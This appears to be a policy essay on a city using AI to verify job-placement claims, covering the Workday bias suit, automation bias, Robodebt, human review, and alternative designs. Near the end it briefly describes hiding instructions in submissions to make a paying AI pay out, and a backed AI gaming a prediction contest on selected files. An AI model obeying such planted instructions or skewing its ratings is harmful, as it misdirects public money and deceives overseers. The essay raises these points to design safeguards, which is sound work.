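American laws against job discrimination cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin thought it made no difference whether a company did that work with software or with people reading CVs.

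She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company hasn't taken part in the hiring decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools participate in the decision because they recommend some candidates and reject others, instead of just carrying out the employer's criteria.

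At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers using the tool would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this. If they didn't know and the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. The EU court was concerned about a similar gap, though over who must explain a score rather than who is liable for discrimination.

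The EU ruling carries more weight because it interpreted the law for all member states, whereas Judge Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. She dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but kept his claims that its tools had an unequal effect.

In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, and in June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to continue. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm podcast, the applicants' later request to sue as a class alleges that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations. That figure measures how unlikely the gap is to be due to chance, not its size. With a million applicants in each of two groups and half of them rejected, a gap of only 1.3 percentage points would reach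 18 standard deviations.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they can't show its tools were used on them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated or how often employers departed from the tools' recommendations.

By the judge's comparison, a verifier that applies a complete rule is close to a spreadsheet. But if the city asks the AI whether a job is "decent" and uses its answers to decide payments, the vendor is doing part of the city's work.

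### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Both legal systems rely partly on human review, so it matters how well people do it. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviewed earlier experiments, many of them on flying or monitoring machinery. People who relied on imperfect aids made errors of omission, in which they missed a problem because the machine hadn't flagged it, and errors of commission, in which they followed wrong advice. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Monitoring suffered most when other tasks competed for people's attention.

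This finding casts doubt on Article 14's requirement of awareness, because someone can know about automation bias and still have only 29 seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act concentrates on the companies that build a system and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

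More recent experiments have used language models. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 percent and the others 85 percent, a gap that grew to 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three faulty cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

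In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, participants followed it up to 90 percent of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor. An employer using such reviewers could truthfully say that a person made every choice, even if the AI had influenced those choices.

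Beck and colleagues (2025) found that the work involved in disagreeing with an AI also affects how many of its errors people accept. In their experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

The participants had less to lose than an official whose name is on a payment, so the results may understate how many mistakes officials would catch. But researchers planted these mistakes at much higher rates than a good system would make them, which probably makes the results look too good, because people are worse at finding rare things. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target, they missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half the images and 30 percent of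 those that appeared in one in a hundred. If the same applies to files, improving the city's AI would leave fewer errors, but reviewers would be more likely to miss each one.

### Robodebt

The Australian government let a weak measurement trigger demands for money. Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's pay, but the tax office mainly held yearly totals. For years, staff at Centrelink, the benefits agency, had compared the two and investigated the larger mismatches, often by asking employers for pay records.

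In 2015 the government began to automate this work under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Centrelink sent people letters telling them to explain mismatches. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce their payslips, the system divided their yearly income by 26, treated the result as their income for each fortnight and calculated a debt. By late 2016 Centrelink was sending about 20,000 letters a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

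Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job. She had no income in the second half, when she claimed benefits and correctly reported zero earnings. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. Her yearly total and the division were both correct, but the average was wrong for every fortnight.

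The change also shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the individual, who now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five or more years earlier and from employers that had since closed. Some people never received the letters. The government sent debt collectors after people and took money from their tax refunds.

Plenty of people saw the problem. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about the errors she was seeing, but the scheme continued. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, began ruling that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal his decisions to a higher level, where rulings were public. It dropped those debts and kept averaging other people's incomes.

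In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

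In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two of its witnesses were mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Robodebt wasn't AI. It was a data match and a division, and an AI that read everyone's payslips could have worked out fortnightly incomes far better. But much of the damage came from the way officials used the result. They treated a proxy as proof, put the work of correcting it on people with few records and little money, and carried on when staff and a tribunal told them it was wrong. The city could do all of this with a much better measurement. If it refused payment whenever a cleaner's payslips were missing, and left her or her provider to prove the job existed, it would be recovering its errors from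 the people least able to find them. (The Post Office did much the same to subpostmasters over Horizon.)

Once people learned that Centrelink was dividing by 26, anyone could show the error with a calculator. AI is more worrying because a language model's mistakes may have no common cause, so each person would have to argue her own case.

### The person who takes the blame

Sometimes the institution can blame an employee who was supposed to catch the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The employee takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, despite having had limited control over what the system did.

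One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew had to take over with confusing information. They responded badly and stalled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on pilot error, although years of automated flying had given pilots little practice for this situation. Elish argues that the blame the pilots received was out of proportion to the control they had, not that they did nothing wrong.

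Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, adds that an institution can blame the machine. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after the bot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount later. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Workday instead attributes the decision to humans. Montgomery thinks both arguments serve to shift responsibility to where no one can enforce it.

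In the city, the official who has two weeks to review 10,000 claims is the likely crumple zone. If a newspaper discovers that the city refused to pay for a woman with a full-time job, the mayor can say that an official reviewed the case, and the record will show the official's login. Whether the official deserves the blame depends on whether she had the time and documents to find the error. If the file contained a payslip for 38 hours and she had half an hour to read it, she may well deserve some. If she saw only the word "refuse", whoever designed her job is responsible.

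Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks many laws make this outcome more likely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such systems. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it anyway makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because human review appears to address the risk. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both for public approval.

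### When review works

Human review is sometimes a real check on a computer's recommendation. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and overriding the recommendation sometimes required a supervisor's approval.

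These workers had information that didn't come from the score, because they had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records. They were also trained for the decision and had the authority to depart from the score. The study was observational, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most, but the reviewers in the less successful experiments usually lacked at least one.

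Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when people were already better than the AI at the task. This suggests that a reviewer is more useful for judging whether an employer sounds genuine on the phone than for adding up hours again. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for accuracy or for their overall performance. An office that judges its reviewers by the number of files they close holds them accountable for speed instead.

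So review can work if the reviewer:

- has evidence that the AI didn't produce or select;
- has time to examine it;
- knows the subject well enough to add something to the AI's reading;
- can overturn the verdict without being punished for it;
- answers for being right rather than for being fast.

Green could accept this list and still ask the city to prove that its reviewers meet the conditions. Some designs make that easier, such as having reviewers judge a file before seeing the AI's verdict, but they still take staff time. Spending half an hour on each of the 3,800 claims the AI rejected would take 1,900 hours, or about a year of work for one person. Accurate reviewers would find the roughly 400 people the AI wrongly failed, and those people's providers would receive about $800,000. The reviewers would miss the roughly 1,200 people the AI wrongly passed, because they would check only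 rejected claims.

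## Safeguards that keep people deciding

A second person reading all 3,800 refusals could find most of the people the AI wrongly failed, but she would start only after the city had chosen the rule, the vendor and the terms of payment. Some safeguards have to be in place before the city makes those choices, and others protect people after a refusal has gone out. Any of these safeguards can be formally adopted without changing who gets paid or how much.

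### Before the first claim

The council can publish a draft rule defining "decent work" before it signs a contract with a vendor, so that the definition doesn't default to what payslips record. The draft could include a dozen anonymised cases, such as a delivery rider with no fixed hours or a cook who spent half the month on sick leave, and show how the rule treats each one. Few residents have an opinion about "20 hours at a living wage", but many will have one about the cook. Former trainees, employers and providers would comment, and the council would then vote.

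There is some evidence that such comments can change a rule. Major League Baseball (MLB) tested an automated strike zone in the minor leagues for four seasons, and officials lowered the zone after players reported that it was taller than they expected, according to Michigan Public (2025). But a hearing is pointless if the city has already bought software that reads only hours and wages, or if only providers attend. A seat on the committee may not give much influence either. CBS Sports' *MLB robot umpires get the green light* reports that the committee that approved baseball's system has six owners, four players and one umpire, so the owners have a majority on their own. Residents can at least check what the city changed in its draft and whether it gave reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

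A good definition doesn't help if the verifier gains from its answers. Gujarat addressed this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool. The city can't take the regulator's place because it saves money on every refusal. Instead, the city and the providers could each pay a fixed share into a pool, and a body with no stake in the bill, such as a state auditor, could choose the vendor at random from those that pass an accuracy test. Random selection achieves little if only one vendor qualifies, or if the winner also sells the city its payroll software and wants to keep that business. It also makes little difference if the qualifying vendors all built their products on the same company's model.

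The city can publish both the 71 percent in any paid work and the 54 percent under the stricter rule, so that neither figure looks like the only possible answer. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Someone reading only one team's report couldn't have known how much its answer depended on that team's choices. The study doesn't show that publishing several results leads to better decisions, though, and the city must still pay on one definition. The city could also defeat the purpose by publishing ten definitions that barely differ, but this would be harder if the rule's critics chose one of them.

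### After a refusal

Somebody has to answer for each refusal, so the city can require a named official to sign it and record which part of the rule the claim failed, which document shows this, and why she discounted any contrary evidence. Skitka and her colleagues found that people make fewer automation errors when they must answer for accuracy. However, an AI can also write the official's reasons, and she can paste them in within seconds. The city could check for this by slipping in files with a wrong recommendation, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons. If the official's reasons repeat the planted mistake, she isn't really making the decision herself.

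The people affected also need contestability, a practical way to challenge a finding and have it reconsidered. To use it, they must first receive notice of the finding. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and sent many of the notices to online accounts they no longer used. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong.

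The city would also send its notices by post, with a list of the documents the AI read. A person who hadn't seen the AI's verdict would hear the appeal and could accept new evidence, such as a letter from the hospital. The cleaner could appeal herself, because her provider may not think $2,000 is worth contesting. The appeal is worthless if the appeals officer runs the same file through the same AI, or if the city allows only five days to answer a 300-page log.

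Appeals alone would not correct the total the city pays. Suppose all 400 people whom the AI wrongly failed appealed and won. The city would then pay for 6,600 people when only 5,400 have decent work, so its overpayment would rise from $1.6 million to $2.4 million. People whose claims wrongly passed have no reason to appeal, so the city still needs random checks of the claims that passed.

Finally, the city needs a rule for suspending the AI, because institutions find it hard to stop a system they depend on. The Australian government kept Robodebt running for years after its own lawyers and a tribunal member had objected. A rule written in advance gives officials less discretion to keep a failing system running. Suppose claims arrive throughout the year, and staff check 100 at random each month and normally disagree with the AI on about 16. If the city suspends the AI whenever there are 25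 or more disagreements, the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month is 1 to 2 percent. If a new version of the model raised the error rate to 30 percent, there would be an 89 percent chance that the city would suspend it in the first month.

Suspension is only possible if there is something to fall back on. In August 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to set A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The formula lowered about 39 percent of the grades teachers had proposed. The government was able to abandon it four days after results day because it already had the teachers' grades. A city that had dismissed its auditors would have no such fallback, even if its contract allowed suspension.

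### Baseball: a machine hears the appeal

Three existing designs divide the work between people and machines differently. In baseball, the umpire judges each pitch that the batter doesn't swing at. The pitch is a strike if it crosses the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate, and otherwise a ball. In 2026 MLB let players appeal these calls to a camera system. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

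Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls (54 percent), according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Umpires make roughly 150 ball-or-strike calls in a game, so players challenged only about 3 percent of them, presumably the ones they thought were wrong. The 54 percent is therefore not the umpires' error rate across all calls.

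The success rate also depends on what people lose if an appeal fails. In each of the first three innings, when a team might still need its challenges later, players won 61 percent of them on average. In the ninth and usually last inning, they challenged more often and won only 40 percent. Similarly, a city that charged a fee for appeals would hear fewer and probably stronger ones, and the share that succeeded would be a poor measure of how often its AI was wrong.

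Some players don't use their right to appeal, or lose it. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without a challenge. The Dodgers' manager barred Andy Pages from challenging after he had lost 14 of his 25 challenges, according to Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). Such a ban makes sense when teammates share two challenges, but in the city, the risk of a similar ban is a reason not to let a provider decide whether the cleaner may appeal.

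MLB had to redefine the strike zone before a machine could call it. The rule book describes a solid shape above the plate, with a top and bottom that depend on the batter's body as he prepares to swing. ABC News' *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks* reported in 2024 that there was little desire to have the machine use that version. The machine uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and running from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height. Independent testers measure each player, and MLB certifies his height before he may appear in a game.

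Until 2024, the top of the rectangle was set at 51 percent of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, the change raised it from 36.7 to 38.5 inches, so a pitch that crosses at 37.5 inches went from a ball to a strike even though the cameras measured the same location. When MLB polled players and field staff in the highest minor league, 54 percent preferred the challenge system, 38 percent preferred human umpires alone and 8 percent wanted the machine to call every pitch.

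### Arbitration: a person issues the award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* reverses the order, so the AI works first and a person decides afterwards. The association, a not-for-profit provider of private dispute resolution, offers the tool for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises their claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

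The parties see only the final award, not the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator reached the result independently or approved the AI's. The law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns of undue reliance on the AI's analysis and notes that nobody yet knows how courts will treat such awards. American courts generally set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, not for an ordinary factual mistake. If the arbitrator misses such a mistake by the AI, the losing side probably has no remedy.

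The association says the tool makes cases 20 to 25 percent faster and 35 to 45 percent cheaper. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes these estimates to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that as of March 2026, four months after launch, the tool had not produced an award in a real case, partly because both parties must consent. The design may well work, but there is little evidence either way so far. Once there are enough awards, the association could publish how often its arbitrators change the outcome the AI proposed.

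Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable", at least for now, for disputes that involve live witnesses or complex facts. The law firm also advises clients to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind". This advice shows how quickly people start writing for the AI, although headings and short statements help human readers too.

### Exams: no AI as sole marker

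Ofqual took a third approach by limiting the AI's role in advance. In a 2024 policy paper, it said that using AI as the only marker of students' work doesn't comply with its rules, which call for human judgement. It was more open to AI that helps check human marking. An examiner therefore has to give the mark, and a student's school can ask for a review by another examiner. If that fails, the school can appeal to the exam board and then ask Ofqual to examine whether the board followed its procedures.

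In 2024 the Texas Tribune reported that a computer would score most written answers in Texas's school tests first, and people would rescore about a quarter of them. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of about 6,000. It described the system as narrower than a general-purpose language model. A student in Texas can receive a mark that no person has reviewed, which Ofqual's rule is meant to prevent. But a ban on sole marking by AI doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so an examiner who glanced at an AI's mark and agreed with it might satisfy the wording.

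| | Baseball | AI arbitrator | English exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines | MLB's committee | The parties' contract and the law | Government sets the content; exam boards write the mark schemes |
| Who measures | The umpire by eye, then cameras on appeal | The AI, from documents the parties submit | Examiners |
| Who decides | The umpire, unless a player challenges | The human arbitrator | Examiners and the exam board |
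| Who hears appeals | The camera system, whose answer is final | Courts, on narrow grounds | Another examiner, then the exam board, then Ofqual on procedure |

### Why a strike is easier than decent work

Baseball can let a machine make the final decision because so much about a pitch is simple. Cameras that neither team controls record the pitch, and the batter and catcher are there to object within seconds. The city's AI gets its information about a job only from documents that an interested party has collected, and an appeal on the cleaner's behalf would come months later, when she might no longer work at the hospital.

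Each baseball team also bats and pitches, so a taller strike zone helps both sides in turn, and neither has a lasting interest in changing it. In contrast, the city always pays the providers, so every hour added to the definition of decent work benefits the same side. Wrong calls are easier to find in baseball too, because every call hurts one team, and that team may challenge it.

It also matters less in baseball whether the definition is right. Some pitches miss or catch the strike zone by less than a tenth of an inch, which umpires dislike, according to a catcher quoted by KSL. Cameras make errors too, and at that margin they may not be much more reliable than a good umpire. But the strike zone doesn't have to match anything outside the game, since a strike is whatever the rules say it is. "Decent work" had a meaning before the council wrote a rule, so a worker with 20 hours a week and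 a dangerous boss can meet the rule without having decent work.

The city can still follow baseball's example and let a machine settle appeals about arithmetic, such as whether eleven payslips add up to 31 hours a week. A person should hear appeals that dispute the definition.

### The power test

Even if a city adopts all these safeguards, the wrong people may have designed them. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors add a "power test" to the usual checks for accuracy and fairness. Auditors would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest the decision.

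| Question | Under the official's proposal | What would improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | An official, who proposed checking every claim by AI | The council explains which alternatives it considered and why hours and pay stand for decency |
| Who controls the system? | The vendor, which holds the model and its logs | A contract with access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and a way to leave |
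| Who gains, and who bears the errors? | The city saves on auditors; providers lose payments and trainees supply the evidence | The city counts everybody's costs as well as its own |
| Who can contest the result? | Perhaps the provider | Trainees can appeal, and have a say in the goal before the system starts |

A city would most easily overlook the third question. If a provider and a trainee together spend one hour collecting documents for each claim, the scheme takes 10,000 hours of their time, or about five full-time jobs for a year. The city's budget would show only the saving on auditors. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to count such burdens when they judge how well the system performs.

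The second question matters most when something goes wrong, because a city that can't move its files to another vendor can't credibly threaten to suspend its current one.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that the test needs no new agency, because institutions can add it to the impact assessments and purchasing reviews they already do. That makes it inexpensive, but the institution being examined would often write the answers itself. The test also has no pass mark, so the city could truthfully report that the vendor controls everything and trainees can contest nothing, then sign the contract anyway. The test would work better if the city couldn't buy the system until the council had approved the answers in public.

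### What logging everything costs

Most of these safeguards need records. An appeals officer needs to know what the AI read, and an auditor needs to know which version of the model was running. Logging everything would provide this information, but people behave differently when they know somebody is keeping a record.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, argue that organisations reshape their work to make it recordable, and that staff then adapt to the records. They build on Philip Agre's observation in the 1990s that a computer can track work only after somebody has divided it into units the computer can recognise. In one of the paper's examples, employers started recording employees' badge swipes, and some people swiped in, stayed briefly and left, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours, which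 meant recording departures too.

The researchers also surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, in 21 countries. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. Some employees became more careful with customers' details, for example. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information to meet their targets and reversed them after the audit. The researchers recruited respondents online and asked them about their own workplaces, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how common these effects are.

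In the city, trainees who know an AI reads their messages may stop telling their providers about a bullying manager. Providers' staff may move difficult conversations to the phone and write notes designed to pass the AI's checks. If the city logs how long its reviewers keep each file open, some will leave files open without reading them, and the log will make it look as though they reviewed those files carefully.

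Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as its instructions and test results, from records that the system produces as it runs. The city could use this distinction to decide what to delete. It can keep the rule, the instructions, the model version and the accuracy tests for as long as it likes, because they contain little information about any individual. For each claim, it would keep the documents the AI read, the AI's output and the official's reasons, then delete the trainee's messages once the time for appeals has passed. The city would lose some ability to investigate old mistakes, but that seems acceptable to avoid keeping 10,000 people's private messages indefinitely.

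### AI as the engine, people as the steering wheel

Even with good records, people can't examine every claim closely. In his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that people judge a small sample of cases while competing AI systems try to predict what people would have decided about the rest. No single AI is in charge, and anyone can enter a better one. *Distilled Human Judgment*, by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and manages only 100. The AI systems whose grades come closest to hers on those 100 would help grade the other 900.

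In the city, each competing AI would give every claim a probability of being decent work before anyone knew which 400 the human jury would judge. The city could score the entries by squared error:

*Penalty for one claim = (jury's answer − AI's probability)²*

The jury's answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An AI that gives 0.9 to a job the jury accepts gets a penalty of 0.01, or 0.81 if the jury rejects it. The AI with the lowest average penalty would win. This rewards an AI for admitting doubt, because an answer of 0.5 gets a penalty of only 0.25 whatever the jury decides.

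Ethereum's supporters have tried the approach on the related problem of dividing money among the open-source software projects the network depends on. *Distilled Human Judgment* describes two competitions, one for allocating this funding and one for spotting accounts run by bots. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a later version in which bots, models and traders bet on how a jury would value each project. These examples don't show that the method would work for payslips.

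The contest appeals to the city mainly because people supply the values and no vendor has a monopoly. But the winning AI copies the jurors' mistakes along with their good sense. If jurors read the same polished files as the AI and never phone an employer to check them, the contest rewards the AI that is most often misled in the same way they are. The competing AIs may also share errors, so having many of them may provide less variety than it seems to.

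An entrant can also cheat selectively. Suppose one provider secretly backs an AI that is accurate on everybody else's files but rates 100 of the provider's own false claims as 0.9 likely to be true. About four of those claims would fall in the jury's sample. Compared with an honest rating of 0.1, the cheating would raise the AI's average penalty by only 0.008 (4 × 0.8 ÷ 400). If the AI's lead would otherwise have been larger than that, it would still win, and the provider would collect $200,000. The city would have to investigate who was behind each entrant and check each AI's errors separately for each provider.

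In September 2025, Buterin warned that if an AI hands out money, people will hide instructions in their submissions telling it to pay them. He preferred an open market of models, in which anyone could trigger a spot check and a human jury would judge it. This would give outsiders a reason to look for tricks, but they would need to see the files, and a city could hardly show them payslips and private messages.

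The cleaner might not notice any improvement. If the jury judged "decency" without a written rule, an AI's prediction of a 35 percent chance of approval would give her nothing to dispute. The council can avoid this by writing the rule first and using the contest only to apply it. It would also need a new sample of claims for the correction formula, since it used the first 400 to pick the winner.

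### What a verifying AI should disclose

A human expert normally tells a court who is paying her, what method she used and how sure she is. The city can require every AI verdict to include similar information. Suppose the council has set the living wage at $18 an hour. The cleaner works 24 hours a week for $17 an hour, plus a night supplement worth $1.20 an hour, and the AI has rejected her claim because of the $17.

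| Disclosure | What it would say about the cleaner's claim |
|---|---|
| Maker's interest | The vendor receives a fixed fee from the pool and has no contract with her provider; another company built the underlying model |
| Definition used | At least 20 hours a week at $18 an hour or more in month six, with paid leave counted as work |
| Uncertainty | Staff accepted 16 of the 152 sampled claims that the AI had rejected, or about one in ten |
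| What it cannot settle | Whether the night supplement counts as pay, because the rule doesn't mention it |

The vendor has to supply the first line, and the city has to check it. Disclosing an interest doesn't remove it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who disclosed this incentive exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. The first line is therefore most useful to whoever can disqualify a vendor.

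The city should estimate uncertainty from checked cases, not from the model's stated confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues found that models of that time tended to state more confidence than their accuracy justified. Newer models may do better, but the city already has a sample of checked cases, so it doesn't need to guess. One in ten is only an average, so the city would ideally report the rate for claims like the cleaner's once it had checked enough of them.

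The last line could change the most payments. If the form allows only yes or no, the AI has to decide whether the cleaner's wage is $17 or $18.20. With a third answer, "the rule doesn't say", her claim would go to an official, as would the claims of everyone else who works nights. The vendor could abuse this answer by sending every awkward claim to the city's staff, who would need about 500 hours to review 1,000 claims at half an hour each. But if the AI never used it, the city should suspect that it was filling gaps in the rule itself. The council could review the unsettled cases every month, decide whether night supplements count toward the wage, and apply its answer to the waiting claims.
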